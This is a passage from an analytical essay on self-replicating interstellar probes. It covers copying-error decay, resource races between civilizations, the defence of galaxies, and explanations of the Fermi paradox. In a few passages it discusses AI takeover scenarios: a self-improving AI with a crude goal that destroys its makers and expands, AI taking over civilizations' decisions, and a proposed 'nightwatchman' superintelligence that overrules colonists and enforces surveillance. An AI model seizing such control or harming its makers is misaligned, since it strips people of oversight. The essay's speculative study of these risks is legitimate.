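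A probe's machine tools would face the same problem, since slightly inaccurate tools make slightly worse tools. Kowald illustrates it with a toy model:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k / (S(n) − D)

S is how well a probe of generation n functions, q is the share of function that each copy retains, T is the time it takes to make the next copy, and D is the level of function at which copying stops. The constant k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function, that copying stops at 10% of the original function, and that the first copy takes 500 years. His probes travel between stars five light-years apart at 1% of light speed. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000, and the expansion never gets beyond 225 light-years.

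High fan-out largely avoids this problem between galaxies, since a third-generation probe would still have 86% of its original function if each generation lost 5%. Copying within each system is harder. A 30-gram replicator has to double its mass about 73 times to reach 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, the mass of a thin-film Dyson swarm around the Sun. If older machines keep copying alongside newer ones, the average machine ends up about 36 copies removed from the first. At Kowald's rate of loss, it would have about 15% of its original function, barely enough to keep copying.

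The result depends heavily on the loss per copy, which Kowald chose for illustration. With a loss of 1%, the average machine would keep about 69% of its function. Most of a swarm's mass is also in collectors, which don't have to make anything. If each machine built a thousand others before it wore out, eight generations would be enough, though growth would be slower.

Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes can protect the stored blueprint and precise measurement and calibration can keep the manufacturing accurate. He would also limit the number of generations. Calibration is more relevant than error-correcting codes here, because the errors Kowald describes build up in the hardware "without a single bit being changed" in the computers.

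Kowald accepts that an error-proof probe is possible but argues that nobody would want one. Extra accuracy takes time and equipment, and builders who live for at most a few thousand years would rather have quick results from nearby stars than a probe that still works 40,000 years later. That may hold for mortal engineers with tight budgets, but it is much less convincing for a civilization run by AGI, which need not have a limited lifespan.

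### Who wins a race to the stars?

If the machines work, several groups may want to use them. Sandberg tells Muehlhauser that studies of replication would help show whether the solar system offers large first-mover advantages that "might pose arms race temptations". He discussed the theory of such races in his 2018 report.

In the simplest case, two groups start from the same place at the same time, and the one with more resources wins everything. It matches its rival's probes in mass and destination and uses its extra energy to make its own faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there. But if the richer group can see this, it can shift energy to those targets and still arrive first, though it must leave some others for later. The poorer group's best hope is therefore secrecy. Its position also improves if both sides reach the speed limit that dust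 imposes, because extra energy then makes probes no faster and the outcome of each launch depends on whose probe happens to survive.

Launching first is often a mistake. A probe that leaves later but travels faster will overtake an earlier one if the delay d satisfies

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where L is the distance and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the earlier and later probes. Over a billion light-years, raising the speed from 80% to 81% of light speed would be worth a wait of about 15 million years, ignoring cosmic expansion. For distant galaxies, then, a lead of a few decades means almost nothing. Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might wait until their technology stopped improving, at which point the richer side would win again. That gives the poorer side a reason to launch early and quietly.

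Gathering resources on the way can also beat a head start. Sandberg describes a race to a destination 200 light-years away. Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources, spends them all on the trip and arrives after 240 years at 83% of light speed. Group 2 can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. If it first spreads to nearby stars, collects their resources and then heads for the target, it can arrive after 214 years, only 14 years later than a beam of light. To win, it has to gather for at least seven years and at most 40, because even light takes 200 years to get there.

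The example depends on Sandberg's assumption that resources are spread evenly through space, at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. In reality, the nearest star system is more than four light-years away, and Group 2 would need nearly eight years to reach it at 55% of light speed. It would then have to build something to capture the star's energy. Sandberg notes that he and Armstrong had estimated it would take about 40 years to make use of a system. That alone would use up the whole margin, so Group 2 would lose this race. The strategy works much better over longer distances. In a race of two million light-years at the same speeds, the margin would be about 400,000 years.

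Sandberg also points out that Group 1 blundered, since it could have claimed the nearby stars itself and then launched for the distant ones.

### The race at home

If resources decide the race, it begins in the solar system, long before anyone launches a probe. Several recent papers from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, discuss this possibility. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They list races to grab resources in space among the problems this would cause. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread extraction and settlement to keep options open.

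It is unclear how much a head start in space would help. In a paper summarized in Forethought's *Our research*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse consider shutting rivals out by occupying scarce assets, such as orbital bands and the best lunar sites, or by shooting down rockets at launch. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it makes a decisive advantage possible. These estimates are judgements that can't be checked against any comparable event.

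In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader doubts that space would matter even as much as the essay suggests, because growth on Earth could give one actor a decisive advantage first. The author replies that a rival could still start an industrial explosion in space before anyone else, or reach resources first and defend them, but is "not sure about this yet". All of Sandberg's analysis of the race for resources depends on whether such a defence is possible.

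### Would a race waste the prize?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the cosmic commons* (1998) that competition would push colonists to use more and more of the resources they found for further expansion. In his model they make short hops, so there are many generations, and selection favours those that use the most resources to expand.

Sandberg replies that long-range probes leave few generations for selection to act on, and that speed takes little energy compared with the space it makes reachable. The radius a civilization has to harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy per probe. Probes fast enough that collisions with the cosmic background radiation would create new particles need about 10⁸ times as much energy as probes at 87% of light speed, but the civilization only has to harvest a radius 464 times as large.

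There are two exceptions. A civilization could use up any amount of material by sending enormous numbers of probes through dangerous dust, or by launching ever more probes in a race where both sides have reached the speed limit. Hanson's worry still applies in the second case, because neither side can gain by going faster but each can improve its odds by launching more. Sandberg doesn't dismiss the danger. He thinks that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the very distant future, when computing would take far less energy because the universe would be colder, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

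### Could anyone defend a galaxy?

In all of these races, Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources once another group has claimed them. His reason is that a civilization able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy what it owns, so an invader would spend resources on the attack and gain nothing. He adds that the threat fails against an invader with a goal other than gaining resources. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gives the example of a civilization that cares only about preventing suffering. It might attack a neighbour that causes suffering, and would be quite happy to see the neighbour's resources destroyed. An AI's goals therefore affect whether the first to expand can keep its gains, but the 2014 interview does not discuss them.

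Sandberg told Muehlhauser it was an open question whether a galaxy's occupants could keep out self-replicating probes. He gave the question two stars because the answer affects how many resources a civilization must devote to defence and whether a very large singleton is possible. By 2023 he thought the balance between attack and defence depended on scale. Weapons in Earth orbit are dangerous because everything is close together, while parties spread across the solar system have months to move out of the way. Once interstellar travel is good, single solar systems may become vulnerable again. Defenders should be safest on the largest scales, because cosmic expansion eventually carries them beyond an attacker's reach.

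Mobility matters as much as distance. Sandberg calculates that a Dyson swarm used as a giant laser could boil away planets many light-years away, but it would be nearly useless against a moving spacecraft. If the target is ten light-years away, the attacker sees where it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive.

A Dyson swarm falls between the two, because its collectors can move but cannot leave their star. By a rough calculation, the whole output of a Sun-like star, perfectly focused on a swarm the size of Mercury's orbit, would be only about four times as intense as the sunlight the collectors already receive. That might damage them, but an attacker with a hundred stars could deliver a hundred times as much, so a lead in resources would help in war as well as in the race to expand.

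Probes that try to slip in pose a different problem for a defender, because the invader needs only one to survive on some asteroid. Ellery cites an estimate that the radio emission from a braking magnetic sail would be detectable about a thousand light-years away, but a 30-gram payload would presumably be much fainter. Sandberg worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas than about explosions, because an attacker who knows enough about a target needs very little energy to harm it. A galaxy full of machines running copies of the same software would be especially vulnerable to such attacks.

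### Rules that travel with the probes

If defence turns out to be much easier than attack, the first division of the stars could last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the owners could in principle hold their star systems indefinitely, and that later trade or gifts would still depend heavily on who started with what. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider bans on owning or using space resources, a requirement for UN approval, and agreements that take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

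Such agreements would be hard to enforce on colonies millions of light-years away. Sandberg warns in the 2018 report that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste once the colonies have lost contact with each other. In another paper on Forethought's list, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose putting a "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. This would be a superintelligent AI powerful enough to overrule everyone else in the colony. It would enforce a narrow universal code and copy itself into every probe the colony sends out.

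They acknowledge that the nightwatchman could lock in the code permanently, require pervasive surveillance, and fail everywhere at once because all the copies are identical. Accurate copying, which answers Kowald's argument, makes the danger of simultaneous failure worse because it would carry any mistake in the nightwatchman's values intact to every colony.

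## What does easy travel between galaxies imply about the missing aliens?

After Muehlhauser sets the Fermi paradox aside, it comes up only once more, in Sandberg's closing list of research topics. He gives one star to the question of how civilizations would have spread in the younger universe. Galaxies were closer together then, but densities were higher, and he asks which effect was larger.

A rough calculation partly answers this, assuming the amount of dust has stayed the same. When distances were half what they are today, the dust would have been eight times as dense and each trip half as long, so a probe would have met four times as many grains. Five billion years ago, distances were about two thirds of today's, so a probe would have met only a little over twice as many grains as now, and sending more spare probes would have made up for that.

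In their 2013 paper, Armstrong and Sandberg run their equations backwards to count the galaxies from which an older civilization could have sent probes here. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from 2.57 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million. They consider such early launches plausible because, by one estimate, 75% of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

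### How surprising is the silence?

Suppose that each of N galaxies independently had a probability p of producing an expander, a civilization that launched probes in all directions by the date in question. Suppose also that people would notice if the probes had come here. The probability of silence is then

P(silence) = (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ exp(−pN)

If N is 2.57 million galaxies, silence is less than 5% likely once p exceeds about one in 860,000. For 388 million galaxies, the threshold is about one in 130 million. If only the Milky Way mattered, silence would be as likely as not even with p at one half.

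Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, works out a fuller version, in which expanders appear at random and each spreads as a growing sphere. The share of galaxies that nobody has taken over is exp(−X). In a universe that did not expand, X would be

X = λT + (π/3)nλu³T⁴

Here λ is the rate at which a galaxy produces expanders, T is the time since they first became possible, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and u is the speed at which the spheres expand. The first term covers expanders from the galaxy itself, and the second covers arrivals from other galaxies. The second term grows very quickly because each sphere's volume increases with the cube of its age while new spheres keep appearing.

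Kipping solves the equation for the real, expanding universe and assumes expanders could start appearing 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Expanders travelling at 10% of light speed would have colonized half of all galaxies by now if one galaxy in a million had produced them. Close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

### Observers in empty places

These calculations treat the Milky Way as a galaxy picked at random. But if expanders prevent new civilizations from arising wherever they settle, humans could have evolved only in a galaxy that no expander had reached. Humans would then find no aliens in the Milky Way however common expanders were elsewhere, so the limit of one in 860,000 would no longer follow.

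How much this matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Kipping compares two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The fact that nobody has taken over the Milky Way is then weak evidence about how common expanders are, since every observer of this kind would find the same.

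The self-indication assumption also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours become more common in proportion to expanders, so that the number of observers varies as

λ exp(−kλ)

where k depends on speed and time. The exponential penalty on common expanders is back, but very rare expanders now count against a hypothesis too, because they imply few civilizations of any kind. The weight is greatest at kλ = 1, when expanders have taken over 63% of galaxies. In the example with 2.57 million galaxies, the corresponding value of p is one in 2.57 million, not far below the original limit. Kipping calls this weighting heuristic.

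Selection doesn't fully explain why we see no expanders, even though it explains why none has reached us. If an expander started a billion light-years away, moved at half the speed of light and visibly altered each galaxy as it arrived, people on Earth could see it coming for a billion years (ignoring cosmic expansion). At 99% of light speed, they could see it coming for only ten million years. Seeing no expanders is therefore much better evidence against slow ones than against fast ones.

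### Why would anyone expand?

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that aliens would have to be strangely uniform for none of them to try. They give five motives:

- Some subgroups would want to colonize. Human examples include religious groups, space enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe.
- Others, whether criminal or oppressed, would want to escape. A group that left fast enough for the edge of the reachable universe could never be caught.
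- A dominant group might send "police probes" everywhere first to prevent colonization or escape.
- A civilization might spread out to survive supernovas, gamma-ray bursts or its own wars.
- It might claim the universe to stop rivals from doing so, even if it would have preferred to leave the universe alone.

Policing and pre-emption are the most general motives for expansion, since they could lead even a civilization with no use for other galaxies to expand. They are also the least likely to produce anything visible. Armstrong and Sandberg say the police probes could remain unobtrusive. A civilization that expands for these reasons might leave every star as it was and step in only when someone tries to launch a probe.

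### The rival explanations

The absence of aliens is harder to explain if millions of galaxies are within travel range. Armstrong and Sandberg think rarity is now a less likely explanation, because intelligent life would have to be many orders of magnitude rarer than earlier arguments required. For extinction to be the explanation, every civilization would have to die out before launching its first probes, and they think this dangerous period could be as short as a few decades. Some civilizations might also settle their own solar system before developing the riskiest technologies. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the weakness of the extinction explanation good news for humanity.

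Shared restraint could explain the missing aliens only if every faction of every civilization held back, even though the civilizations had never been in contact. Armstrong and Sandberg say this may stretch "credulity". They also doubt that a technology ceiling is the explanation, because it would have to apply to anything any species could invent. That objection seems weak, because physics is the same for every species, so a real limit on intergalactic travel would stop all of them without any coincidence.

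Easy travel between galaxies barely weakens one explanation for the missing aliens, which is that their probes are already here. The first civilization to arrive could have programmed its probes to stay hidden and to stop latecomers from building their own. This requires a decision by only one civilization, so cultures don't need to agree.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue against most of these explanations on the grounds that a single exception would break the silence. But that is true only if expansion is feasible and people would notice it. They write that "discreetly grabbing the cosmos would only be slightly harder than blatantly doing so". Once inside the Milky Way, probes could surround one star with collectors, or put small collectors on planets in about a dozen systems, and use the energy to reach every other star. Probes travelling within the galaxy could be slower, and would give off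 little radiation as they braked.

Both conditions can go into the formula:

P(silence) = (1 − F) + F exp(−pqN)

F is the probability that intergalactic expansion is feasible at all, and q is the share of expanders that people would notice. If people would notice only one expander in a thousand, the limit on p loosens from one in 860,000 to one in 860. If there is a 30% chance that the engineering cannot work, the probability of silence is at least 30%, however many civilizations there are. Someone who starts with that doubt, and thinks noticeable expanders would be common if expansion were possible, should conclude from the silence that expansion probably isn't possible.

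### Perhaps nobody else exists

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord respond to the paradox that Sandberg's earlier paper had sharpened. They argue that the puzzle comes from treating guesses as known values. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply one best guess for each step, such as the share of planets that develop life. If several steps could be far less likely than their best guesses, an empty galaxy is quite probable even when the average estimate is high.

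They illustrate this with nine unknown factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that such a galaxy is empty is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they draw each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

Their real estimate treats the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This gives a 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens. Accounting for it raises the chance to between 39% and 85%, depending on which evidence they use. The highest figure relies on nobody having settled this part of the Milky Way, so the selection objection seems to apply to it.

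This undercuts the 2013 verdict on rarity. Adding 2.57 million galaxies raises the required rarity by about six powers of ten, which is a small change when the uncertainty spans a hundred or more. But much depends on how wide that uncertainty is. When Sandberg and colleagues use the spread of estimates in the literature instead of their own judgement, the initial 38% falls to 10%.

They also ask whether the absence of aliens is a bad sign for humanity. In their model, it is much better evidence that life rarely begins than that civilizations soon die. It lowers their median estimate of the share of planets that develop life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it reduces the expected lifetime of a civilization by at most about half.

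### Perhaps they have not arrived yet

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models expanders as bubbles that appear at random and grow until they meet, as in boiling water. The model allows a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change to a galaxy. If the probes are fast enough and the delay long enough, cosmic expansion lets the visible edge of the bubble advance faster than light, and nobody outside can see it coming. (Nothing in the bubble breaks the speed limit, because the probes are already in place and the changes begin locally.)

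Most civilizations could stay at home without affecting this model. Olson notes that it works best when expanders are rare, because each bubble can then grow very large before it meets another. The follow-up, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), accounts for the selection effect by considering only human-stage civilizations that appear in galaxies no expander has transformed. The model doesn't always predict an empty view. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), modest assumptions in Olson's work lead to a bubble about a billion light-years away that covers between 0.1% and 1% of the sky, equivalent to a circle about 7 to 23 degrees across.

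Robin Hanson and his co-authors argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that humans appeared surprisingly early. If intelligent life has to pass several very unlikely evolutionary steps, most of it should appear later, on planets that stay habitable for much longer than Earth. They call aliens loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Loud aliens would explain why humans appeared so early, because once they have filled the universe, there is no empty space left in which a new civilization could appear.

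The hard steps also make the figures from 2013 less alarming. If there were six such steps and the clock started at the Big Bang, the chance of having finished them by five billion years ago would be about 7% of the chance today. Most of the 388 million galaxies would have had too little time. But Kipping notes that other researchers have strongly challenged the hard-steps model, and he designed his own calculation so that it doesn't depend on the model.

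### Perhaps they are ordinary

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes that the Milky Way contains a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, with technology only somewhat better than ours. None builds a Dyson swarm, because the technology is out of reach or nobody needs the power. They may send out slow robotic probes, but they stop exploring after meeting about 100 others at the same level, out of boredom and fear of what the probes might become. With probes traveling at a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilization would reach that point after about 1.9 million years, having explored roughly 0.1% of the galaxy.

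The figure of 100,000 is a rough midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between one civilization and one for every star. Corbet supports the idea of a technology ceiling by citing evidence that scientific papers have become less disruptive and that computer chips are improving more slowly. This evidence shows at most that progress has slowed in a few fields on Earth.

Corbet admits that the weakest part of the proposal may be its need for every civilization to stop sending self-replicating probes. Even at a thousandth of light speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, so if more than one in 33,000 of these civilizations kept sending them, the chance of silence would be below 5%. If intergalactic travel also works and the other 2.57 million galaxies are just as crowded, the limit falls to about one in 86 billion. It isn't plausible that boredom would stop civilizations that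 consistently, so the proposal needs a technology ceiling low enough to rule out long-lasting, self-copying probes, including slow ones.

### Could AI explain the silence?

Even if civilizations tend to build AI that destroys them, this may not explain the empty sky, because the AI could still expand. Olson lists an accidental AI catastrophe among the causes of expansion. In that scenario, a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as maximizing its performance, has no reason to stop at the edge of its planet or galaxy.

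AI would therefore explain the silence only if it nearly always killed its makers and then failed, stayed at home or remained hidden. It could fail if it became dangerous before it could run mines and factories without people. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes Michael Garrett's proposal that AI may destroy or destabilize civilizations before they are established on more than one planet. An AI that wiped out its makers at that stage and then broke down would leave nothing behind to spread through space. If the AI could keep itself running, the proposal would need another reason for it to stay at home.

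Sergey Popov offers such a reason in a 2026 article that Ivliev also describes. As civilizations become too complex for their members to manage, AI takes over more decisions. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI may see no point in it.

Ivliev thinks AI makes the paradox worse. Once AI can run and extend industry away from the home planet, which he guesses humanity could achieve in 50 to 200 years, interstellar probes become cheap. A ten-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth receives in nine hours. Even an AI that rejected empire might want backups of its civilization around other stars. Ivliev writes the condition as

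pV > c

where p is the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy an undivided civilization, V the value it places on surviving and c the cost of the backups.

Ivliev expects this kind of expansion to be quiet, with small probes that lie dormant for long periods and copy themselves only under strict control. He thinks even quiet probes should have reached the solar system by now, so he concludes that no old civilization in this part of the galaxy developed automated space industry.

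His reply to Popov is partly persuasive, because whether expansion is rational depends on the AI's goals, and only some goals would require backups. The inequality is less convincing because it omits how much a backup would reduce the loss. His conclusion also assumes that there are no probes nearby, which nobody has established. Vidal and colleagues point out that researchers have barely begun to search the solar system systematically. On Earth, erosion and plate tectonics would probably have removed any artefacts more than four million years old.

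### What the searches have found

Astronomers search for galaxy-scale engineering by looking for waste heat. A civilization that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would dim the galaxy in visible light, but it would have to release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. The Ĝ survey, which Sandberg and colleagues use in their estimate, covered 100,000 galaxies and found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. Only a small number could contain one that used more than half.

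Other astronomers have looked for galaxies that are too dim for how fast they rotate, or for whole galaxies enclosed by absorbing material. Vidal and colleagues report that none of these approaches has found a promising candidate. Searches for heat from individual stars in the Milky Way have found dozens of candidate Dyson swarms, but Corbet notes that another astronomer has questioned them, and none has been confirmed.

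If the 100,000 galaxies were independent samples, the Ĝ result would mean that fewer than about one in 33,000 has a civilization using that much of its light. This limit is 26 times weaker than the limit of one in 860,000 from the first calculation, and the samples are not independent, because an expander would take over neighbouring galaxies together. But the selection objection has much less force here, because people could have evolved on Earth whether or not someone had transformed a galaxy a hundred million light-years away. The survey would have missed more restrained civilizations, such as one that used a hundredth of its galaxy's starlight.
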